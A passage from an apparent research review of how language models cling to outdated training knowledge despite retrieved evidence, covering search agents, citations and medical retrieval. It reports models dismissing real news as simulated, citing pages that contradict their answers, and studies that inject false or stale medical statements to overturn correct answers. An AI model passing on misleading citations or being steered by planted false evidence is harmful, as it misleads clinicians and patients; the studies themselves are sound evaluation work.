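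Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, produced the best-known examples of disbelief about real events. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, while offline, accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of tricking it about the date. It accepted the date and apologised once it could search the web. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from the same month, describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. Summaries of the model's reasoning described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5 as nonexistent.

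In February 2026, a user posted reasoning summaries in which Gemini 3.0 Pro described search results as "almost certainly simulated" and took news from that year as a sign of satire or an alternate reality. It still correctly answered that Pete Hegseth led the Department of War. The user said the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time and text treating the present as hypothetical.

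These are anecdotes from people who noticed something odd, so they don't show how often it happens. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related tendency, warning that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by claiming that crabs are fictional. A true report of an event after training can contradict the training data in a similar way. Models are sometimes right to be suspicious, since many of the experiments described above give them invented documents about moved capitals and altered biographies.

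ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026 seems to be a different problem, because ChatGPT answered the same prompt correctly two days later when it searched the web, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the Web so why don't they*.

*ViAdminShift* (November 2026) systematically tests a milder form of the same problem. It asks 16 models about places that Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform merged into larger units. Without a date in the prompt, 12 models gave only the old information in 89% to 100% of answers. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 6% to 70% of answers, and a system prompt with a date after the reform reduced their rate to between 0% and 38%. Many models would have shown that they knew about the reform if the question had named it, so an outdated answer does not always mean that the weights lack the newer fact.

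Unfamiliar dates also don't usually cause trouble by themselves. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the date in the system prompts of small Llama models. Some implausible dates led to refusals, including one that gave 1963 as the model's knowledge cutoff, but the performance losses nearly disappeared with plausible dates. Neither test supplied documents about recent events, so neither shows how often a reasoning model dismisses a true report as fake and then answers wrongly.

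### Whether reasoning helps a model update

Reasoning usually helps when the evidence is already in the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested models on facts that change over the course of a long text. Turning on reasoning improved overall accuracy for Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5, with the largest gain (15.4%) on questions that connect several facts. *LIR³AG* (2025) found that reasoning models in RAG systems gave much better answers to questions that needed several steps. In tests by Pagadala and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, corrected nearly all of its wrong closed-book answers.

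Reasoning does not generally make a model better at judging sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models gave sources with impossible statistics about as much weight as sources with valid ones, and found a source more persuasive when it described plausible-sounding methods. Reasoning can also stray from the retrieved text. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) measured how faithful search agents' reasoning was to the text they had retrieved. Among agents trained only on whether their final answers were right, the best scored just 0.586 on HotpotQA.

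In most of the harmful cases, either the model wrote its conclusion before the evidence arrived, or the new fact looks implausible next to what the model remembers. The second kind is a particular concern for over-reliance because a true correction can look implausible to a model with a firm false belief. A vague association, such as the one between Tesla and malaria, should be easier to correct, but these studies did not test that difference directly.

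Comparing the over-reliance rate (OR) with reasoning on and off would not settle the question either, because reasoning also changes which closed-book answers are wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that, for 10% to 20% of facts, the strongest models could recall the answer only when they reasoned. Suppose that without reasoning, a model gets 200 questions wrong from memory and still gets 40 of them wrong after reading correct documents, an OR of 20%. With reasoning, it recalls 80 of those answers. If it still gets 36 of the other 120 wrong after reading the documents, its OR rises to 30%, even though its errors fall from 40 to 36. A fair comparison would use the same questions in both modes and count the errors that remain once the model has the correct document.

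## Search systems that find the evidence and do not use it

In most of the tests above, researchers put the correct document in the prompt. A search assistant has to find it first, and can fail at several steps and keep an outdated answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three OpenAI models in its series. The researchers told Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's website. PayPal (2026) had announced on 3 February that Enrique Lores would succeed Chriss, and Lores took over on 1 March.

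A search assistant first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query and receives a list of results, each usually with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). The model can answer from the snippets or open a page first, and it adds citations as it writes. OpenAI's developer documentation lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, so a log can record which of them the model took.

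### When the assistant does not search

Models differ greatly in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. The developer's instructions explain only part of such differences. When o4-mini received GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

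If a fact has changed since training, a model that doesn't search has little chance of answering correctly. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 288 questions about such facts, with words such as "currently" to signal that the answer might be recent. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, and none of the answers they gave without searching was correct.

ChatGPT probably failed at this first step when it denied Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026. Hours after US forces seized the Venezuelan president, *WIRED* asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen." Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, writing in *Columbia Journalism Review*, blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's search assistant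 also denied the capture. A Perplexity spokesperson told *WIRED* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to spend less computation on the answer.

If the Tow Center is right that ChatGPT did not search, ChatGPT had no correct document to ignore, and its denial was an ordinary closed-book error. Luna's answer about PayPal looks much the same, but forcing a search for every question about current events would fix only ChatGPT's error, because Luna already searched in all 1,747 of its tests on changed facts. The Tow Center's inference is indirect, though, because a model that searched and then dismissed the results as fake, as Gemini 3 has done, could have given the same denial.

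### Queries that favour the old answer

Luna's PayPal query contained Chriss's name and restricted the search to PayPal's main website. That would exclude the newsroom announcement about Lores, because PayPal's newsroom is on a different domain. The published trace doesn't show whether any of the 18 results named Lores, so the example may be partly a failure to find the evidence rather than a failure to use it.

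A search query based on the model's original answer can return pages that support that answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) planted a wrong hypothesis before the search began. A Luna model then repeated the hypothesis in its queries and more often retrieved pages that supported it. But the test used a search engine that matched words, so repeating the hypothesis could have produced this result even if the model had no preference for evidence that agreed with it.

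The search software can also be biased, because many retrievers are built on language models that have memorised facts too. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) shows that such a retriever can rank passages containing the answer it memorised above passages that fit the question. A retriever trained while Chriss was PayPal's chief executive might therefore rank old articles higher even for a neutral query about who holds the job.

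Kale's error analysis suggests that most wrong answers about changed facts come from problems with the search. Annotators sorted cases in which a model had searched and still answered wrongly. For three of the four models, they attributed 84% to 89% of the errors to poor queries and poor or outdated sources, and 11% to 16% to failure to use good evidence. The published shares for the fourth model, GPT-5, add up to 107%, so they are unreliable.

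### Answers from snippets

Walters and colleagues studied the later steps with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, Luna's reported training cutoff. The facts covered drug labels (62), company finances and listings (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior company officers and stock-index membership (13), and the classification of chemicals as carcinogens (8). Without searching, Luna correctly answered 23% of a set of open questions about these facts.

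They first ran Luna with OpenAI's own web search. They then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. Two of the six were Gemma-4-31B with and without reasoning. Some prompts were open questions, and others were requests to check a claim, supply a quotation or citation, or find the outdated line in a list of facts. Every prompt included the date. The table gives percentages, and the accuracy column excludes cases where the model declined to answer.

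| Model | Opened no page | Correct on open questions | Cited page contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own search | 53.6 | 93.5 | 2.6 |
| Luna, saved results | 9.9 | 91.8 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4 | 94.4 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6 | 92.4 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9 | 95.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.6 | 92.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning | 56.5 | 89.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 85.8 | 9.4 |

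With the saved results, models gave the outdated answer in 6.4% of episodes where they opened no page (87 of 1,366). The rate was 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it (8 of 632), and 1.7% when they opened one without citing it.

This gap doesn't show that reading only snippets causes the errors. Qwen3-8B and the two Gemma configurations opened the fewest pages, so they gave most of the snippet-only answers, and they may also be worse at using what they read. Luna opened far fewer pages with its own search than with the saved results, yet it judged claims more accurately (97.5% against 89.6%), though the two searches returned different results, which could also explain the difference. Good snippets are evidently enough for many simple questions. In Kale's tests, four models answered 85% to 91% of questions about changed facts correctly from a summary of the titles and snippets of just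 two search results.

Snippets cause more trouble when they contain both the old answer and the new one. Of the sports facts, 72% had a snippet with the athlete's current club, and 70% had one with the former club. The open models gave the old club 20.2% of the time when they answered sports questions without opening a page, but in only one of the 48 cases in which they opened and cited one. In many of the snippet-only cases, the model could have copied the old club from a search result instead of remembering it.

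### Putting the page in the prompt

To distinguish failing to find a page from failing to use it, Walters and colleagues gave three models 50 claims that a footballer or basketball player still belonged to a former club. The models judged each claim with no evidence, with search results to explore, or with the player's current Wikipedia page already in the prompt. The table shows how often they endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

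| Evidence | Gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma made errors because it never opened a page during this test. When the page was in the prompt, it corrected all 25 claims it had endorsed from memory, so its over-reliance rate (OR) on these questions was zero.

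Qwen benefited less, but memory doesn't explain most of its remaining errors. Without evidence, it endorsed only one outdated claim, though it could also reply that it couldn't verify a claim. So at most one of the eight errors it made with the page can repeat an error it made without it. The outdated claims named a player's old club, and a player's page usually lists former clubs, so Qwen may have treated a mention of the club as support. With a request for sources added to the prompt, its errors rose from 8 to 12.

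With the page in the prompt, the models also didn't need to use search tools and didn't see the other nine results, some of which named the old club. The test therefore shows that these models do much better when they don't have to search, but not how much of the gain comes from reading the full page. Keeping all ten results in the prompt and adding the page would show this.

Pagadala and colleagues found a similar gap on harder questions. They gave two search agents questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory, and in some runs they included the old answer in the conversation. Even when a page with the right answer was first in the results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting a decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with putting a neutral passage there. Nemotron gained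 less partly because, in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage, it searched until it reached its 20-round limit and gave no answer.

When Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20, the share of documents containing answers that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

The question's position in the prompt may also matter, because in a search the question comes before everything the model retrieves. Walters and colleagues reran 157 checks that models had failed, repeating the full prompt after each opened page, and the models passed 41 of them. Rerunning the same checks without the repetition would show how many of these recoveries were due to chance.

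### The old answer in the final layers

Walters and colleagues then looked inside three open models that sometimes gave the old club with the current page in the prompt. Each prompt listed four statements about a player, the first of which gave the old club, and then asked for the player's club. A second version added the current Wikipedia page. The researchers read each club's score at every layer with the logit lens and a related method, the Jacobian lens, and calculated two differences:

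change for the new club = its score with the page − its score without it

change for the old club = its score with the page − its score without it

One of the players was Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96. Qwen answered Barcelona, but gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle given the same prompt.

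The next table gives the average changes over the upper third of the layers, measured with the logit lens. The scales differ between models, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful.

| Model | Answer with the page | Cases | Change for new club | Change for old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
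| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

The page raised the new club's score even when the model answered with the old one. Walters and colleagues conclude that the models did not suppress the old club enough. In Qwen and gpt-oss, the new club typically led early in the upper layers before the old one overtook it near the end. In Gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

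Gemma fits the conclusion best because suppression almost disappeared in its failures, though it had only nine. In the other two models, both changes shrank to between 33% and 39% of their size in successful cases, which suggests the page had a weaker effect overall. The Jacobian lens shows a larger shortfall in suppression for all three models. The choice between two clubs depends on the difference between their scores, so boosting the new club more could have corrected the answer just as well as suppressing the old one more.

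These scores also don't show that the old club came from the model's weights, because the model could have copied it from the prompt's first statement. The experiment would be closer to a test of memory against a document if it removed that statement and included only players whose old club the model names when asked without any documents. The researchers didn't alter any component to see whether the answer changed, so the analysis describes the failure but doesn't establish its cause.

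### What a citation can show

When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that gave a different value, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. A user who followed the link beside an outdated answer would often have found the correction. The PayPal citation was misleading in another way, because the article was old enough to support the wrong answer.

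Contradictions are also common outside this set of changed facts. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 761,495 citations from ten search models with the cited pages. The language model classified 30.6% of the citations as seriously misrepresenting the page, and the rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across the search models.

Even a citation that supports the answer doesn't show where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also helped cause the model to make that statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany could answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees. The answer and citation would look the same as if the model had taken the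 fact from that page.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, chose its citations by matching words. They took short phrases from its cited answers, added each phrase to another document without any supporting facts, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random and 57% if the model had earlier marked it as relevant but not cited it. This is good evidence of shallow matching, but the test did not measure how many of the original answers came from memory.

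Experiments on one model's internals suggest that answering and citing are partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B with short documents such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, in this case Uganda. A 20% increase in the strength of the components involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected answer accuracy.

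A missing citation doesn't show that an answer came from memory either. In Amani and colleagues' data from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in search results that the reply didn't cite. Another 15% to 20% or more had no support in any result the researchers could check, and these claims were the least accurate.

Changing the cited page is a better test of whether the model used it. If someone replaced Chriss's name in the old PayPal article with an invented one and Luna still answered "Chriss", the name would have come from somewhere else. Luna might have remembered it or taken it from another search result. If the name were replaced in those results too and Luna still answered "Chriss", memory would be the likely source.

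## What the failure means for medical retrieval systems

Medical advice changes, but the text that language models learn from still contains the old version. For decades, doctors routinely prescribed beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, after a heart attack. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists this practice among recommendations that were later withdrawn or narrowed, in this case for patients whose hearts still pump normally. Beta-blockers remain standard treatment for many patients with weakened hearts, so the right answer depends on a measurement of how well the heart pumps, which the question may not mention.

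Two different errors can cause a retrieval system to repeat the old advice, and both lead to the same unnecessary prescription. One is over-reliance, where the model repeats what it learned in training even though the search returned a current guideline. The other occurs when the model's training data included the change, but it follows an old guideline that the search returned.

Citations can make outdated advice look verified. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked Mistral 24B whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. The model answered that they can and cited a 2014 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical trials. Cochrane had updated the review in 2023 and called for more large trials before anyone changed practice. Mistral had no document in its prompt and cited the review from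 memory, but a busy doctor could easily assume it had looked the answer up.

### Old advice in the training data

Cochrane often repeats a review when new trials appear. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 questions that it had reviewed more than once, and its conclusion had changed for 512 of them. When they asked eight models those 512 questions without providing any documents, the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) would produce the outdated one about a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the models remembered the old reviews.

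The training text of OLMo 2, which is public, provides better evidence. Vladika and colleagues counted how often it contains the title of each review. Older titles generally appear more often, probably because they have had longer to spread across the web. Adding the top result of a PubMed search to the prompt raised the macro-F1 scores of five models by 3 to 16 points, but only to between 35 and 42 out of 100. The search did not favour the newest review, so the added abstract may sometimes have supported the old verdict.

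A test based on clinical guidelines shows more clearly that models retain outdated advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between two versions of a guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and the other two wrong answers 2.9% combined. The outdated recommendation therefore made up 84% of its wrong choices, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing.

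Accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer advice appears less often in training text. When asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice, so they did not simply prefer older advice. Giving models search tools changed accuracy by −3.15% to +14.14%, so access to medical sources was not enough to solve the problem.

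### When the search returns old advice

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. They tested 12 models on these recent medical reversals and on 33 older ones that predate the models by years. Accuracy was 88% to 100% on the older reversals and 61% to 90% on the recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, dropped from 100% to 87%. The gap was statistically significant for ten models, but the two sets contain different questions, so some of it may come from differences in difficulty.

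The researchers then gave six open models the current recommendation for each of the 87 medical cases. Each model answered at least 86 correctly and corrected 97% to 100% of the answers it had got wrong without a document. The published counts add up to 184 corrections out of 186 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate (OR) of about 1%.

That is far below the rates for the open models in HealthContradict, but the task was much easier. Each document was a single line giving a year and a recommended approach, and the prompt told the model to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The result shows that these models accept a plain correction when told to, but not that they would find the same correction in a long guideline.

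The same instruction made the models very easy to mislead. The next table shows how many correct closed-book answers became wrong after the models received one outdated recommendation.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 | 34 of 55 | 17 of 48 | 20 of 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 | 33 of 54 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 | 12 of 60 | 11 of 38 | 20 of 48 |
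| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 | 26 of 75 | 7 of 42 | 21 of 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 | 12 of 46 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 15 |

Every model abandoned its correct answers most often in medicine. GPT-5.5 abandoned 89% of its correct medical answers, although it had answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly on its own. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which instructions GPT-5.5 received, so its results may not be comparable with those of the open models. The samples used to test GPT-5.5 outside medicine were also small.

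With a neutral prompt that gave only the document's year and recommendation, outdated advice overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct medical answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 75% and 66%. The neutral prompt therefore makes a model less vulnerable to old advice. But the researchers tested current documents only with the stronger instruction, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong answers a model would keep if it saw a correct document with the neutral prompt.

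In another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a publication date did little to help. They kept an old recommendation unchanged and asked about it on two dates, one before official sources withdrew it and one after. Given only the dates, Llama-3.1-70B switched from the old answer to the new one in 7 of 50 cases. It switched in 47 when the prompt included a sentence giving the date the advice stopped applying, and in all 50 when a small table gave the same information. An old beta-blocker guideline therefore needs a label with the date another guideline replaced it, because its publication year alone is unlikely to be enough.

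Recognising that advice is outdated didn't guarantee a correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded when asked about each one separately, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions.

### False evidence in an official tone

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models would follow medical evidence that, unlike an outdated guideline, could never have been true. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, is built from 203 questions that compare treatments, each with reports of the relevant clinical trials. The researchers replaced the name of the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. An altered trial might report, for example, that heroin improved patients' health.

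The nine models sometimes answered "uncertain" about the strange treatments when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered trials than for the originals. In one reasoning trace, a model suggested that a SIM card in a trial report might be a flat, absorbable material.

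Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The questions ask what the given studies found, so a model that reports a benefit from heroin has read the text correctly. A made-up word could be the name of a new drug. But a doctor would object to the heroin trial before summarising it, and a model that doesn't object could pass on bad advice to a patient who knows less than a doctor.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure closer to the vulnerability rate (VM), because it counts only the questions that a model first got right. The study added one false statement supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the false statement overturned 51.5% of initially correct answers.

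The apparent source mattered more than most other features. False statements that resembled guidelines or hospital documents overturned 69.5% of correct answers, plain assertions overturned 65.2%, and claims attributed to the patient overturned only 18.5%. Invented exceptions to a rule and altered thresholds were especially effective. An outdated guideline combines an official source with specific rules, which helps explain why the stale medical recommendations were so persuasive.

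Zhou and colleagues also ran a version with a supporting statement for every option, true for the right option and false for the others. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 70.5%, but 18.7% of the originally correct answers became wrong, so the models must have corrected a similar number of errors. These averages imply that the models corrected roughly 44% of the originally wrong answers. The rest stayed wrong, though the models also had several false statements to choose from.

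Extra reasoning did not reliably protect models. It reduced the share of correct answers that were overturned from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On a set of very hard questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search for evidence cut the share from 81.5% to 16.1%, but Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% of its correct answers with search.

### How many documents must be correct

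Retrieval is worthwhile only if correct documents fix more answers than incorrect ones spoil. Let r be the share of questions for which the system supplies a correct document, and suppose that it supplies an incorrect one for the rest. Then

error with retrieval = r × (error with a correct document) + (1 − r) × (error with an incorrect document)

Setting this equal to the error without a document gives the break-even share:

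r = (error with an incorrect document − error with none) ÷ (error with an incorrect document − error with a correct one)

In HealthContradict, GPT-4o was wrong 22.5% of the time without a document, 2.5% with a correct one and 35.5% with an incorrect one. Its break-even share of correct documents is (35.5 − 22.5) ÷ (35.5 − 2.5), or about 39%. The table repeats this calculation for the other larger models, using Zhang and colleagues' published accuracies, and adds each model's expected accuracy if 90% of documents were correct.

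| Model | Accuracy without documents | Break-even share of correct documents | Accuracy if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 39% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 71% | 90.2% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 71% | 88.1% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 92% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | Never | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | Never | 66.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B never break even because they made more errors with a correct document than with none, so even a perfect search system would have lowered their accuracy. But these results depend on the prompt. Han and colleagues re-ran the test using the models' chat format, and the limits calculated earlier from that re-run imply a break-even share of about 87% for Llama and 86% for Meditron3-8B. Retrieval could therefore help Llama, while Meditron would need a more accurate collection than the table suggests.

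The two conditional rates show why the break-even share varies so much. Let a be the model's closed-book accuracy. If correct documents never spoil a right answer and incorrect ones never fix a wrong answer, the model breaks even when

r ÷ (1 − r) = (a × VM) ÷ ((1 − a) × (1 − OR))

Suppose OR is 10% and VM is 30%. If a model is right 60% of the time from memory, retrieval improves its accuracy only when more than 33% of the documents are correct. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 75%, because that model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. If the second model's OR rose to 50%, its threshold would rise to 84%. Over-reliance therefore makes retrieval less useful even when most documents are correct.

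We can make a similar estimate for the recent medical reversals. From memory, Llama-3.1-70B got 23 questions wrong and 64 right. It corrected all 23 when given current advice, but abandoned 58 of its 64 right answers when given outdated advice. It would therefore break even if 58 ÷ (58 + 23), or about 72%, of the documents were current. If more than about 28% of the documents about recently changed treatments were outdated, the model would do better without them, at least under that prompt.

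These calculations assume that every question comes with one document, which is either correct or incorrect. Real systems usually retrieve several, and many are irrelevant. In HealthContradict, giving models both a correct page and an incorrect one raised GPT-4o's accuracy but slightly lowered Meditron3-8B's. A fuller calculation would add terms for mixed and irrelevant results, each with its own error rate.

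The formula also assumes that the documents are equally reliable for questions the model knows and questions it doesn't. This is probably too optimistic for advice that has just changed, because the documents and the model's knowledge are then both often out of date. The formula counts every error equally and doesn't allow the model to decline to answer. HealthContradict has only 81 questions, so even without these problems the break-even shares would be rough estimates.

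### What clinicians found when they rated real answers

Automated tests usually control which document a model receives. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts evaluate systems that had to find their own documents. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without retrieval. The search supplied 16 passages per question from sources such as PubMed, textbooks and clinical guidelines.

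The experts judged a passage relevant if it supported at least one statement that a good answer had to include. Only 22% of passages did, and 31% of questions had no relevant passages. Together, the passages covered about a third of the necessary statements, so the model could not have found most of the necessary information in them, however it used them.

Both models also used the relevant passages poorly. Of about 3.5 relevant passages per question, GPT-4o cited 1.8 on average and Llama cited 1.2. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Retrieval reduced the share of entirely factual answers by 6 points for GPT-4o, from 68%, and by 1 point for Llama, from 39.5%.

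The ratings of individual statements come closest to distinguishing cases where the search failed from cases where the model didn't use the evidence it found. When a retrieved passage supported a necessary statement and GPT-4o cited the passage, retrieval raised the completeness score for those statements from 68.2% to 71.7%. When GPT-4o did not cite the supporting passage, retrieval lowered the score from 65.3% to 60.6%. For Llama, the score rose from 50.5% to 56.9% with the citation and fell from 57.2% to 56.0% without it.

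These scores can't be converted into an OR because they measure whether an answer included a necessary statement, and an answer can leave one out without repeating a false belief. But Kim and colleagues collected answers with and without retrieval for every question. Matching the false statements in the two sets would show how often a model repeated an error despite being given a passage that corrected it.

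Retrieval worked much better in a study with a small, well-chosen collection. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) used two German guidelines, one on strokes and one on narrowed neck arteries. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated answers to 85 questions. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly from memory and 57.6% with passages from the guidelines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6%.

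Four models with retrieval gave 340 answers, and the specialists rated 50 of them as wrong. One of the researchers traced 40 of the wrong answers to retrieval, 8 to misuse of adequate text and 2 to unclear questions. Wrong answers from misusing adequate text made up 2.4% of the total, though this leaves out answers that were inaccurate but not rated as wrong. In one of the eight misuse cases, a model misread the age limits for an operation that removes part of the skull after a stroke, so over-reliance on memory can account for at most seven of the 50 wrong answers.

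The two studies differ mainly in what the search could return. Vach and colleagues wrote their questions about the two guidelines in the collection, whereas the American system searched a huge body of medical text and returned mostly off-topic results. Vague patient questions and long case histories probably also made that search harder.

Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested two products already on the market: OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for health professionals, and three versions of the search assistant Perplexity. Neurologists rated 3,640 answers to 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, without knowing which system had written each answer.

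The three Perplexity versions were correct 60%, 80% and 81% of the time when they could search the whole web, and 78%, 88% and 89% of the time when the researchers limited the search to two neurology websites. OpenEvidence scored 82%. Answers from the basic version of Perplexity that cited at least one non-professional source had half the odds of a better rating.

The ratings don't show whether a wrong answer came from a poor search, a misreading or the model's memory. Masanneck and colleagues ran the tests in March 2025, and both companies may have changed their systems since then. Restricting a system to chosen websites also doesn't prevent outdated advice if those websites keep their old guidelines online.

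Even published research can contain conflicting advice. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and asked them standard questions about medicines sold in Australia. They compared sets of abstracts chosen for similarity to the question with sets chosen to contradict each other as much or as little as possible. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. A search that ranks text only by similarity can easily return such abstracts together, because an old and a new study of the same drug use much the same words.

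### Potential harm and actual harm

The best evidence on harm comes from MedMisBench, for which 14 clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 cases. Of these, 75 ended in a wrong answer. In 34, the model had adopted the false claim and the reviewers judged that the answer could cause serious harm. Zhou and colleagues report this as 38.2% of reviewed cases, which is equivalent to 45% of the wrong answers. Every case contained deliberately false information, so these figures are not rates of dangerous answers in ordinary use.

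The reviewers rated potential harm, and no patient acted on the answers. The other studies used exam questions, guideline questions or written enquiries, and none followed patients, so these studies cannot show whether over-reliance has injured anyone.

Tracing a patient's injury to this failure would take unusually complete records. An investigator would need the model's answer, its answer to the same question without the documents, the documents in its prompt, and proof that a clinician or patient acted on what it wrote. If a patient took beta-blockers unnecessarily, the investigator could not tell from the medical record alone whether the model ignored the new guideline, the model found only the old one, or the doctor had not heard about the change.

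### What a hospital should test

A hospital that plans to use a retrieval system should first ask the model each question several times, in different words and without documents. It should then repeat each question with a correct document, with an outdated or false one, with both, and with whatever the real search returns. The instructions should match those in the final product, because changing the instructions changed the results so much in the tests of stale advice. Clinicians should mark where the correct document answers the question, so that testers don't count an incomplete passage as evidence the model ignored.

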